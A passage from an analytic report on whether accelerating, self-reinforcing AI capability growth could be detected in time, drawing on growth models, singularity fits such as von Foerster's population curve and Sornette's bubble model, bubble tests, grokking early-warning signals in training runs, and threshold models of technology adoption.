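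A figure of 9 per cent per point corresponds to φ of about 0.56, below the threshold of 1 at which the loop would become self-sustaining. If φ stayed at that level, growth would settle at 2.3 times its rate without AI's contribution. But the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining depends heavily on r. With r = 1.9, the top of the range of central estimates, the requirement would fall from 15 to 8 per cent per point, so 9 per cent would be enough. The comparison is imperfect because Ho and Whitfill's r covers only research labour, whereas Cunningham and colleagues also include computing power.

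The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the contribution of each additional point is probably rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge newer systems to be probably approaching the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, but no system yet designs its own successor without people.

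The loop could also cross the threshold and then fall back, because AI may speed up only some of the steps research requires. If two necessary processes each use half of the computing power, cutting one's use to zero only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress then depends entirely on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

Experiments could impose another limit. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they need to. Ord concludes more generally that measuring the returns over a limited period cannot establish whether growth will eventually explode, because the returns may change later. He suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

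### Whether AI's contribution changes slowly enough

Clarke and colleagues found that the indicators work only if the system responds within about a tenth of the time over which the driver changes. φ would therefore have to take more than 20 years to approach its threshold if the return time is two years, and about nine years if it is 11 months.

AI's role in research is changing much faster than that. Chan and colleagues cite figures for Anthropic in which AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI reported 100-fold growth over six months in the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding.

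None of these figures measures φ. A company can automate most of its coding while the need for experiments or good ideas still limits its progress, and φ would then rise much less than the share of code it automates. But φ would have to change far more slowly than any of these measures to leave the indicators enough time.

When φ changes quickly, the growth rate is also a poor guide to where the threshold is. With λ = β = 1 and n = 0.5 again, and no delay, a φ that rises from zero by 0.4 a year passes the threshold after two and a half years. By then growth has risen from 0.5 to only 0.88 a year, and the doubling time of A has fallen from 17 months to nine and a half. Progress has clearly sped up, but the growth rate shows no distinct change when its equilibrium disappears. If φ then rises to 1.2 and stays there, the singularity comes about 2.8 years after the threshold. Until then, bringing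 φ back below the threshold would prevent it.

This only partly resembles rate-induced tipping. The growth equation has no unstable equilibrium at a positive growth rate, so growth cannot end up on the wrong side of one by lagging behind. If φ jumped from 0 to 0.8 overnight and stayed there, growth would still climb smoothly to 2.5 a year and settle. In this model, whether growth runs away depends on the level of φ. How fast φ changes determines how far the growth rate lags behind its equilibrium and whether the indicators have time to respond.

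Rate-induced tipping may better describe the institutions around the loop. Chan and colleagues worry that capabilities could grow faster than society can steer or adapt to them. Regulators and safety researchers might cope with a given level of capability if they had ten years to prepare, but fail if they had one. For the loop itself, recovery slows too little or too late to give a useful warning, so the average growth rate is more promising to watch.

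## Detecting accelerating growth in AI capability

Progress arrives unevenly, so acceleration is hard to detect from the average growth rate, even though watching that rate sounds easier than timing recovery from shocks. Even under steady exponential growth, several improvements sometimes come close together by chance. An observer has to distinguish these runs from acceleration while there is still time to act.

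### How soon an ideal observer could tell

Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer with almost every advantage would take to detect acceleration. In their model, improvements called ideas arrive at random, and in this calculation each idea multiplies A by the same factor. If the average arrival rate stays constant, A grows exponentially. If the returns parameter r is above 1, each idea makes the next one arrive sooner on average. The observer records the wait before each of the first n ideas, then decides once whether the rate has been constant or rising.

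The acceleration per idea, ℓ, is the amount by which each idea raises the natural logarithm of the arrival rate. With the central estimates λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, an idea that improves A by 1 per cent raises the arrival rate by 0.39 per cent, so ℓ is 0.0039. An idea that doubles A raises the arrival rate by 31 per cent, so ℓ is 0.27.

Early waits carry very little information, because the rate has hardly changed yet. After k ideas, its logarithm has risen by kℓ. The evidence in the next wait, measured as the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio, is about (kℓ)²/2. The wait after ten ideas is therefore worth a hundred times as much as the wait after one. Added up over n waits, the evidence comes to about ℓ²n³/6. A given level of confidence requires a fixed total, so n³ must grow in proportion to 1/ℓ², and n in proportion to ℓ to the power −2/3. If the chances of a false alarm and of a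 missed acceleration are both 5 per cent, the formula for small ℓ is

n ≈ 3.19·ℓ^(−2/3)

When the acceleration per idea is one eighth as strong, detecting it takes only four times as many ideas. The total acceleration at detection is then half as large, so an observer can detect progress earlier when it consists of many small steps.

The table gives exact results for ideas of four sizes. In each case, A initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months. The last column shows the time left until the finite-time singularity.

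| Size of each idea | Ideas needed | Growth in A by then | Speed-up by then | Average time to decision | Average time left (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 130 | 3.6-fold | 1.7-fold | 6.6 months | 10.1 months (9.4 to 10.8) |
| 10 per cent | 30 | 17-fold | 3-fold | 11.4 months | 5.6 months (4.4 to 6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 512-fold | 11-fold | 17.3 months | 1.7 months (0.9 to 2.8) |
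| Tenfold | 5 | 100,000-fold | 89-fold | 24.9 months | 0.3 months (0.1 to 0.6) |

The warning time ranges from just over a week to ten months, depending on the size of a typical idea. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this size has no direct counterpart in the data. These figures are also illustrations rather than forecasts.

A warning is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose ideas double A and a government needs twelve months to put safeguards in place. To have a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time, it must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. The illustration begins at 4.5 months, so the government would have less than a 95 per cent chance even if it started before the observer recorded the first idea.

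### What the observer has to know

The ideal observer knows the original arrival rate, the exact value of ℓ to test for, and when the acceleration would have begun. All ideas are the same size, and the observer sees each one as it arrives. Real observers see model releases, benchmark scores and research papers, and have to work out which of them represent improvements.

Ideas are hard to count. For example, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an internal model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. It soon withdrew three because of a sign error. An observer could have counted 722, 719 or 372 ideas, and none of these numbers measures improvements to AI itself.

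Not knowing the original rate also slows detection. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that the observer would need about 1.59 times as many ideas. If that holds, detection takes about 207 ideas in the 1 per cent case, which leaves seven or eight months, and about 14 in the doubling case, which leaves roughly two weeks.

Not knowing ℓ is a more basic problem. For any fixed number of ideas, some acceleration is too weak to distinguish from none. If the acceleration can be arbitrarily weak, a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can miss up to 95 per cent of cases. For example, the test that requires 130 ideas in the 1 per cent case would detect an acceleration a tenth as strong only about 9 per cent of the time. Detecting this weaker acceleration reliably would take about 600 ideas.

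Before testing for accelerating growth in AI capability, an observer can decide on the weakest acceleration that matters. A negative result then means that acceleration of at least that strength is unlikely, though growth may still be accelerating more weakly.

The calculation also doesn't cover repeated checks after each new idea, which produce more false alarms, or an acceleration that begins at an unknown date. Both are closer to what a real monitoring programme would face. But a real observer may have information that the model leaves out. For instance, a company can see how much of its research is done by AI without inferring it from the timing of improvements.

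### Accelerations that look alike

Even a correct finding that growth is accelerating does not show whether A will become infinite by a fixed date. That depends on the total time needed for all successive gains, all the way to infinity. As Ord explains, the answer therefore depends on growth at levels of capability that nobody has yet observed.

Suppose that A has a growth rate of 1.0 a year, and that a year later the rate is 1.5. At least three smooth curves fit these two measurements:

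| Growth rate of A | Start | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by a fixed amount each year | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Rises by a fixed percentage each year | 1.0 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.4 |
| Rises along a hyperbola | 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.5 | 3.0 | infinite |

Growth is faster than exponential in all three cases, but only the hyperbola has a singularity. After six months, the highest and lowest rates differ by 4 per cent. By the end of the first year, A has risen about 3.4 to 3.5-fold on every curve. An analyst who assumed a hyperbola would predict a singularity in two years, while another with the same data would forecast a growth rate of 2.5.

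Ord gives an example in which monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent. If it keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, AI capability (A) grows faster than exponentially but never becomes infinite. Much of the economic modelling of AI excludes this case, because it assumes that the speed of progress is proportional to a power of A, and under that assumption any faster-than-exponential growth ends in a singularity.

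Without an assumed formula, local measurements can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. They are still evidence, because an explosion becomes more plausible if each increase in A raises the growth rate. Ord suggests also asking whether that effect is strengthening or fading, and how far developers can shorten the generation time.

Li and colleagues' test assumes an observer who knows that growth either stays exponential or follows a particular accelerating path, so rejecting one means accepting the other. In reality, a shift to a faster steady growth rate could also trigger an alarm, which limits what the test can establish.

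### How the scale changes the answer

As with chess ratings, whether AI capability is growing faster than exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the same AI systems can be scored by a measure A or by its natural logarithm, and the logarithm is 1, 4, 9 and 16 in four successive years. A is then about 2.7, 55, 8,100 and 8.9 million. Growth is faster than exponential if the yearly growth factor rises, as it does for A, from about 20 to 148 to 1,100. The logarithm grows more slowly than exponentially, because its growth factor falls from 4 to 2.25 to about 1.8.

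The Epoch Capabilities Index behaves roughly like the logarithm of A, so acceleration would appear as an upward bend in its otherwise straight trend. Requiring the index itself to grow exponentially would be a much stricter test than looking for this bend.

Accelerating growth can stay close to steady growth for a long time. In the smooth version of Li and colleagues' model, where ideas are so small that chance no longer matters, the singularity comes after about 16.7 months. If the index gains 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in A, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, it has gained about 12 points halfway to the singularity, compared with about 8 under steady growth. To detect the acceleration at that point, an observer would have to rule out a few unusually good models or a change in the benchmarks as the source of the 4-point difference.

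If A reaches a singularity, becoming infinite at some date, its logarithm does too, although the logarithm rises much less steeply beforehand. Ord therefore argues that the choice of scale matters less for whether growth leads to a singularity than for whether it is faster than exponential.

The time horizon is an exception. It could become infinite even if a model's ability is limited. If a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate of h per hour, it completes a task that takes T hours with probability exp(−hT). It succeeds half the time when T is 0.69/h, so the time horizon grows without limit as h approaches zero.

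| Fatal mistakes per hour | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.9 hours |
| 0.08 | 8.7 hours |
| 0.06 | 11.6 hours |
| 0.04 | 17 hours |
| 0.02 | 35 hours |
| 0 | infinite |

The error rate falls by the same amount at every step, but the horizon rises by a quarter, then a third, then a half, then doubles, and finally becomes infinite when the error rate reaches zero. A chart of the horizon would show accelerating growth even though errors fall at a constant rate.

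Ord compares an infinite time horizon to the singularity that physicists once found at the edge of a black hole, which later turned out to come from their choice of coordinates. A model with one might still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work, and another model might do the tested tasks with far less computing power.

Computing efficiency could also become infinite without AI surpassing people at everything. Ord points out that recent progress has relied heavily on training on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not make a model excel at tasks whose answers can't be checked this way. An analyst therefore needs to decide what an infinite value of the chosen measure would mean before testing for acceleration.

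### A singularity date that has passed

Some forecasters go further than testing for acceleration and estimate the date of the singularity. The best-known attempt concerns population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to estimates of the world's population going back to the time of Christ:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

Here N is population, t₀ is the date at which it becomes infinite, and K and k are constants. The best fit had t₀ = 13 November 2026 and k = 0.99, which makes the annual growth rate roughly 1 divided by the number of years left until t₀. The typical error was about 7 per cent over nearly two thousand years of data.

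That date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The choice of day was partly a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the fit had an error of plus or minus 5.5 years.

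Even that range depends on the hyperbola being the right formula. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page that lets readers adjust the curve, points out that a singularity around 2100 also fits reasonably well if k is 1.17. A modest change in the shape of the curve therefore moves the date by more than seventy years.

The formula predicted population well at first. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that it was more accurate in the 1970s and 1980s than many demographers' projections, and that population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* finds that population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994. By both accounts, the formula was still close more than thirty years after publication. But its prediction for 2020 is about 27 billion people, more than three times the actual number.

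The growth rate would have revealed the problem much sooner. The hyperbola requires growth of 2 per cent a year by 1977 and 3 per cent by 1994. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5 per cent by 1994. As Cohen tells DeGeurin, the peak came just as the fit appeared. Population stayed close to the curve for decades because unusually fast growth in the 1960s had put it ahead of the curve's predictions. Someone forecasting AI from a hyperbola should therefore check whether the growth rate is still rising as the formula requires, as well as whether the latest score lies on the curve.

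Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster gave the date tongue in cheek and expected social or biological limits to bring population under control. On that reading, the singularity showed that the trend could not continue past 2026, but not when or why it would end.

### Looking for oscillations before the date

Didier Sornette, a physicist at ETH Zürich, developed a more detailed singularity fit for financial bubbles. His log-periodic model adds oscillations that speed up as the critical date approaches. If H is the logarithm of a price, the model is

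H = a + b·(t_c − t)^m + d·(t_c − t)^m·cos(ω·ln(t_c − t) − φ)

Here t_c is the critical date, m controls how sharply growth accelerates, and ω is the frequency of the oscillations. The remaining constants set the height of the curve, the strength of the acceleration, and the size and starting point of the oscillations. Each cycle is shorter than the last by the same factor. For example, if ω is 7 and one peak comes 24 months before t_c, the next three come about 10, 4 and 1.6 months before it.

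Sornette's explanation is that traders alternate between copying and trying to get ahead of one another, in cycles that shorten as a bubble grows. Runchey reports in *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials* that Sornette's studies of crashes consistently find ω between about 6 and 8, and that Sornette's group monitors 25,000 assets a day.

The model's record in markets is mixed. In July 2009, Sornette's group predicted that Chinese shares would most likely crash between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month. The warning was useful, although the date fell outside the stated window.

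Other researchers doubt that the oscillations are real. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2006), George Chang and James Feigenbaum examined American share prices before the crash of October 1987 and found that the data contained almost no information about the frequency of the oscillations. A group that monitors thousands of assets will also find some convincing patterns by chance, so a few successful warnings don't establish how often the model is right.

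Runchey proposes fitting the same formula to METR's time horizons. The formula is attractive because it could be proved wrong in several ways. The critical date may pass without a regime change, the fitted m may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, or the predicted oscillations may not appear. An ordinary exponential corresponds to m = 1 with no oscillations. Runchey objects that METR does not state comparable conditions that would prove its exponential trend wrong.

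The proposed mechanism is competition between AI companies. They might alternate between racing to release models and pausing to raise money, train new systems and review safety, with each cycle shorter than the last. Runchey does not fit the model to data, and says that METR's series is too short to estimate the model's seven parameters reliably.

The formula also doesn't match the usual model of the AI research loop. When m is between 0 and 1, H is finite at the critical date and only its slope becomes infinite, whereas in the usual model the logarithm of capability itself becomes infinite. A failed fit would therefore count against the first kind of singularity without ruling out the second, which is the kind most theorists of the loop have in mind.

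Log-periodic oscillations may be absent even if growth is heading for a singularity. Li and colleagues' model produces them because each idea multiplies the arrival rate by a fixed factor. But when each idea doubles A, the average rate oscillates by only about 3 parts in a thousand trillion. The oscillation reaches 11 per cent when each idea makes progress ten times as fast, which at their parameter values requires each idea to improve A roughly 370-fold.

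In this model, ω falls between 6 and 8 only if each idea multiplies A by between 7 and 15. Even then, the oscillation would be at most about 0.1 per cent. These figures are averages over many simulated histories, aligned by the date each one explodes, which a real observer wouldn't know in advance. The model leaves out competition between companies, which could produce larger cycles. But a failure to find oscillations would be evidence against Runchey's mechanism, not against acceleration.

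### Tests for bubbles and for an economic singularity

Economists have a test for explosive growth that does not require a critical date. It starts from an equation much like the one behind critical slowing down:

y(t) = ρ·y(t−1) + random shock

If the autoregressive coefficient ρ is below 1, the series returns to its equilibrium after a shock. If ρ is exactly 1, which economists call a unit root, shocks never fade and the series wanders. If ρ is above 1, each departure grows. Most unit-root tests check whether ρ is below 1, but a right-tailed test checks whether it is above 1, and so whether growth feeds on itself.

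Peter Phillips, Shuping Shi and Jun Yu developed the best-known version of the test in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles* (2015). A bubble that bursts can look unremarkable in a long record, because the fall cancels the rise. Phillips, Shi and Yu therefore run the test on many stretches of the record, with different start and end dates, and take the largest test statistic. Searching many stretches makes a large value more likely by chance, so they run the same search on simulated series with ρ = 1 and use the results to set the alarm threshold.

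"Testing for Multiple Bubbles" applied a test for explosive growth to American share prices from 1871 to 2010, dividing prices by dividends so that a rise in company payouts would not look like a bubble. The test detected several well-known booms, including those before the crashes of 1929 and 1987. It also detected the dot-com bubble from late 1995, more than four years before the market peaked. The test can detect explosive growth early, but it does not show how long the growth will last.

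Nobody appears to have published a careful application of this test to AI capability, and the choice of scale would largely decide the result. If A grows by a steady 5 per cent a month, ρ is 1.05 for A itself, and the test would indicate explosive growth even though the growth rate has not changed. The logarithm of A rises by the same amount each month, so steady growth corresponds to ρ = 1 with a constant added to the equation. A positive result on the logarithm would therefore be much more informative.

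The test suits one form of acceleration, the fully automated research loop with a three-month deployment delay. In that loop, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which corresponds to a monthly ρ of about 1.11. But a single step from one steady growth rate to a faster one can also trigger an alarm, because in data that include the step, monthly gains are larger where the level is higher, and this is the pattern the test detects.

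AI has no obvious equivalent of dividing prices by dividends. An analyst could adjust capability for growth in spending, staff and computing power to see whether progress is faster than those inputs explain. This would help distinguish a self-reinforcing loop from a surge of investment. But AI's success also attracts investment, so the adjustment could remove part of the feedback the analyst wants to detect.

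The economist William Nordhaus looked for acceleration in the wider economy. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he asked how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, such as workers and ordinary machines. If substitution is easy enough, cheaper computing can keep raising the growth rate. Otherwise, the inputs that remain scarce limit growth, however cheap computing becomes.

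The share of income that goes to computing can help tell these cases apart. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, with values above 1 meaning easy replacement. Suppose computing's share is 5 per cent and the amount of computing rises tenfold relative to all other inputs. In a standard model where each input earns what it adds to output, an elasticity of 2 would raise computing's share to about 14 per cent. An elasticity of 0.5 would cut it to about half a per cent, because computing would have become abundant while the inputs it depends on had not.

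Nordhaus tested several such predictions, including that capital's share of income would be rising and that productivity growth would be accelerating. He concluded that a singularity was not near, because most of the tests came out negative and the trends that did point towards one were too slow.

His tests partly address Ord's objection because they check for a mechanism that could sustain acceleration, rather than relying only on the shape of a growth curve. But his data predate the recent spread of generative AI, and the degree of substitution could change as AI learns to do more kinds of work. National accounts would also be slow to show a research loop accelerating inside a few companies, because productivity and income shares would reflect it only after other firms had begun to use what it produced.

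## Tests in training runs and in the adoption of AI

In the usual model of the AI research loop, growth has a single equilibrium, so the model lacks the lake's second stable state. Narrower parts of AI may resemble the lake more closely. A neural network in training can stay in one state for a long time and then move abruptly to another, and a firm may keep its old way of working until enough other firms have changed theirs. Training runs are also convenient for testing warning signs, because researchers can repeat them many times and include runs that never change abruptly.

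### Networks that generalise late

Grokking is a delayed jump in a neural network's ability to handle examples it has not seen. The standard case is addition on a clock face with, say, 97 hours. Researchers train the network on half of the 9,409 possible sums, and within a few hundred steps it gets all of those right. It still does badly on the other half, because it has memorised answers without learning to add. Thousands of steps later, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbs to nearly 100 per cent. Accuracy on the training sums gives no warning of this rise because it is already perfect.

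In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) found a case simple enough to solve. A classifier has to separate two clouds of points that differ in one direction, while d other directions contain only noise. The outcome depends on the ratio of d to N, the number of training examples. Below a ratio of 1/2, the classifier eventually gets every new point right. Above 1/2, the noise contains a false rule that fits every example, and the classifier never becomes fully accurate. Just below 1/2, the false rule almost fits, and training stays near that rule for a long time because the error hardly changes in some directions. The delay before the classifier becomes accurate grows without limit as the ratio approaches 1/2. Beck and colleagues compare this to critical slowing down.

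A rough calculation shows how long the wait can be. Let b be the weight the classifier gives to the useful direction, s its total weight on the noise directions, and σ the size of the noise. Accuracy on new points reaches 98 per cent when b is twice σs. Late in training, s settles at a fixed value while b grows only as the logarithm of time, so the wait is proportional to exp(2σs). It is about 400 times as long if σs settles at 6 as it is if σs settles at 3. The value at which s settles is higher when the ratio is closer to 1/2.

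The driver here is the ratio of d to N, which stays fixed throughout a run, so the slowing down appears when comparing runs with different amounts of data, as one might compare lakes with different phosphorus levels. This does not imply that fluctuations within a single run grow larger and slower as the jump approaches. A long delay is also weak evidence of a nearby critical point. Gning and Dohmatob (2026) show in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* that distinct mechanisms can produce similar learning curves, and that the edge where a model can only just fit its training data is a separate regime.

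### Signals measured before the jump

Several papers from 2026 look for signals inside the network. One candidate is the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of training matters. Researchers take two small batches of examples, A and B, update the network on A and then B, reset it to its starting point, and update it on B and then A. The defect is the distance between the two results, divided by the product of the sizes of the two updates.

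In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) tracked the defect in networks with about 290,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The networks learned six operations of clock arithmetic, such as addition and multiplication. Four of the operations led to grokking. In all 12 runs on those four, three per operation, the defect began to rise before the network generalised, by 600 to 1,600 steps at the standard learning rate. But the defect also rose 30- to 50-fold for the two operations that never led to grokking, so Xu describes the rise as necessary but not sufficient.

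The division in the definition may explain part of this. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ, which batch A pulls towards 0 and batch B towards 1, each in proportion to the distance. For θ above 1, the defect is 1/(θ(θ − 1)). It rises 45-fold, from 0.011 at θ = 10 to 0.5 at θ = 2, although the curvature of the error is the same everywhere. The defect can therefore rise just because the updates are shrinking, as they do once a network has memorised its examples.

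A second paper, Xu's *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026), extends the test to two language-like tasks. In SCAN, a network with 1.5 million parameters turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network with 150,000 parameters reads a string of brackets and tracks how deeply they are nested. Xu counts a signal when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting level. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs generalised, and the signal came first in 11 of them. The other run generalised at step 2,500 with no signal. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs generalised, and the run-by-run results show a signal between 200 and 65,000 steps before each did.

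The signal gives little indication of when the jump will come. The table shows two groups of three runs that differ only in their random starting conditions.

| Task and learning rate | Signal at step | Network generalised at step |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| SCAN, 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| Dyck, 0.0001 | 9,000 | 32,000 |
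| Dyck, 0.0001 | 13,500 | 29,000 |

The signal appeared at the same step in two SCAN runs, but one took four times as long as the other to generalise. Among the Dyck runs, the one with the earliest signal was the last to generalise.

Xu reports that the lead time follows a power law, growing slightly faster than the total time to generalisation. This law can't predict the jump, because it needs the date of the jump as an input. A similar pattern would also appear even if the signal came at the same step in every run. If that were step 1,000, a run that generalised at step 2,000 would have a lead of 1,000 steps, and one that generalised at step 20,000 would have a lead of 19,000. The exponent between those two points is 1.28. Xu finds exponents of 1.27 for clock arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck.

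Experiments that deliberately change the defect are better evidence of a connection. Suppressing the part of each update that lies outside the network's main direction of travel delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. Amplifying the defect halved the time to generalisation on Dyck but made no difference in clock arithmetic. On SCAN, Xu reports that amplification gave a 32 per cent speed-up over the fastest ordinary run, but the step counts in the same passage (8,500 against 9,500) imply about 11 per cent. Stronger amplification on SCAN stopped the network from generalising within the time allowed.

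In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how widely a network's internal activity spreads. Their index is 1 if the activity spreads evenly over all available directions and 0 if it lies along only one. In ten runs on clock arithmetic, the index fell below about 0.61 an average of 1,020 steps before the network generalised. With 128 directions, 0.61 corresponds to an even spread over about 19 of them. The fall came before generalisation in all ten runs, but that result is still compatible with a true success rate as low as 69 per cent.

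Truong and colleagues also use the index to forecast the remaining time, on average 12,370 steps ahead, with a 95 per cent range of plus or minus 6,000 steps. An observer can compute the index during training with little computation. But the threshold was 0.655 on a different task, so an observer would need earlier runs on the same task to set it. The index also collapsed in networks with a simpler design that never generalised, so a low value can be a false alarm.

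In contrast, the main signal in Wang's *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) is visible only in retrospect. Wang simulates how a large update to one parameter would spread to others, and fits the size s of the largest cascade to the number of parameters N with the formula s ∝ N^D. For clock arithmetic, the exponent D averaged 1.12 before generalisation and 0.92 after it. D crosses 1 at the jump to generalisation, but the crossing is clear only when Wang measures time in each run from its jump.

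Wang also reports that D differs between successful and unsuccessful runs 100 to 200 epochs beforehand, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 in the runs that generalised and 1.75 in those that did not. Even this comparison relies on hindsight, because Wang sorted the runs by their eventual outcome. D also describes a group of networks of different sizes, so someone watching a single run could not calculate it.

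### A jump set off by noise

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, propose that the network is stuck in a valley until noise from the random batches of examples used in training moves it out. They tested the idea on a network with only 170 parameters and two features to learn. From a random start, it learned both in about 10 epochs. When they started it in a state that captured only one feature, it stayed there for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned the other.

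If noise sets off the jump, the logarithm of the average wait should rise linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. Larger batches average out more of the noise, and a lower learning rate makes each random push smaller. Varying the learning rate gave very nearly a straight line. The wait is therefore extremely sensitive to these settings. For example, if the average wait is about 150 (exp(5)) times some basic time, halving the learning rate raises it to about 22,000 (exp(10)) times that basic time.

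As with other noise-induced jumps, the record just before the escape need not differ from the record long before it. If the average wait is 5,500 epochs and the valley does not change, the chance of escape in the next 100 epochs is about 1.8 per cent, whether the network has been stuck for 10 epochs or 5,000. Estimating the height of the barrier and the strength of the noise would be more useful than looking for a trend.

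A simple experiment could help distinguish this account from one in which slow internal changes prepare the jump. Researchers could copy a network partway through the wait and continue training each copy with the batches in a different random order. The copies should generalise at widely scattered times if noise triggers the jump, but at about the same time if internal changes determine when it happens. The answer may differ between tasks, since Ersoy and Wiesner suspect that "grokking" covers several mechanisms that look alike.

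### From small networks to frontier models

The networks in these experiments had between 170 and 1.5 million parameters. They trained on small, fixed sets of examples, often with strong weight decay, which constantly pushes the parameters toward zero. Xu used strong weight decay because grokking would otherwise have taken too long to study. Frontier models are far larger, learn from much more varied data and acquire many abilities in the same run. A signal found in networks learning clock arithmetic might still appear in frontier models, but these experiments give no estimate of how often it would appear or how often it would be a false alarm.

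One difficulty is that a large model may learn different things at different times. Truong and colleagues cite a study of language-model training that found grokking-like changes that were not synchronized. An average over the whole model could then rise smoothly while individual abilities jumped. To monitor a particular ability, researchers would have to know which examples test it, and they may have no such examples for an ability that no model has yet shown.

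Progress across the whole field of AI depends on new ideas, computing power, investment and many separate models, so it has no single set of parameters in which to measure a commutator defect. A reliable signal in one training run would give warning about one ability in one model. That warning would mostly reach the company training the model, because outsiders rarely have access to a model during training.

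### One threshold can set off a cascade

The sociologist Mark Granovetter offered a simple explanation of abrupt collective change in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). In his model, each person joins in once enough others have, and the number required differs from person to person. Granovetter's main example was a riot, but the model also applies to firms deciding whether to use a new technology.

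Suppose ten firms have thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. The firm with threshold 0 adopts AI on its own. Every other firm needs at least two existing users, so adoption stalls at one. Now suppose one of the firms with threshold 2 hires an enthusiastic manager, and its threshold falls to 1. It adopts, and two users are enough for the remaining firm with threshold 2 to follow, then the firm with threshold 3, and so on until all ten have adopted. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5.

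The adoption record would have given no warning of this cascade, because the number of users stayed at one until the threshold changed. In a large population, though, the model can produce critical slowing down. Let F(x) be the share of firms whose threshold is x or lower. If a share x uses AI in one round, F(x) uses it in the next, and the system is at equilibrium when x = F(x). Near equilibrium, a small disturbance is multiplied in each round by the slope of F at that point. As in a nuclear chain reaction, the disturbance lasts longer as the slope approaches 1, and at 1 it no longer dies away.

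For observations one round apart, that slope is the lag-1 autocorrelation. The calculation assumes that firms give up AI as readily as they adopt it. If firms never give it up, adoption cannot return to its earlier level, and an observer would instead have to look for ever larger bursts of imitation after each new adoption.

### The second-hand electric-car market

The best available test of these ideas on technology adoption is a study of electric cars. In *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point*, Boulton, Buxton and Lenton (2025) analysed advert views on Auto Trader, the UK's largest car-selling website, from 2018 to July 2023. Their state variable was the daily share of views that went to electric cars. About 94 per cent of the adverts were for used cars. They call the signals "opportunity" signals because they regard a switch to electric cars as desirable.

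Five events caused brief, sharp rises in the share: two government announcements about banning new petrol cars, one fuel shortage and two jumps in fuel prices. Boulton and colleagues could use these events much like the experimenter's push. For each one, they counted the days until the share had fallen three quarters of the way back to its earlier level. Recovery took more than six times as long in June 2022 as in November 2020. With only five events, they could not say whether the trend was statistically significant.

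The events also differed in kind. A government announcement is over in a day, whereas fuel can stay expensive for weeks. Interest in electric cars may have lasted longer after the later events because those events lasted longer. Measuring recovery relative to the height of each spike adjusts for the size of the shock but not its duration.

Boulton and colleagues also computed the usual indicators, autocorrelation and variance, in a two-year window. Both rose, with Kendall's tau of 0.76 and 0.89 respectively, and the rises persisted across a range of smoothing and window settings. To test for chance, they shuffled the data 10,000 times and found trends as strong as these in 1.6 per cent of cases for autocorrelation and fewer than 0.1 per cent for variance. But shuffling removes all memory from the series. A stricter test would use artificial series with constant memory, as Dakos and colleagues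 did with their simulated stock. Boulton and colleagues acknowledge that the spikes also break the assumption of small, independent shocks.

Views of cars priced between £10,000 and £20,000 appeared to tip in December 2022, and the indicators had risen beforehand. But the researchers chose these price ranges because they seemed to have tipped, and most trends within individual price ranges were not statistically significant. Many electric cars leased in 2020 also came up for resale in early 2023, which increased supply and lowered prices. Boulton and colleagues consider this a plausible reason for the increase in views.

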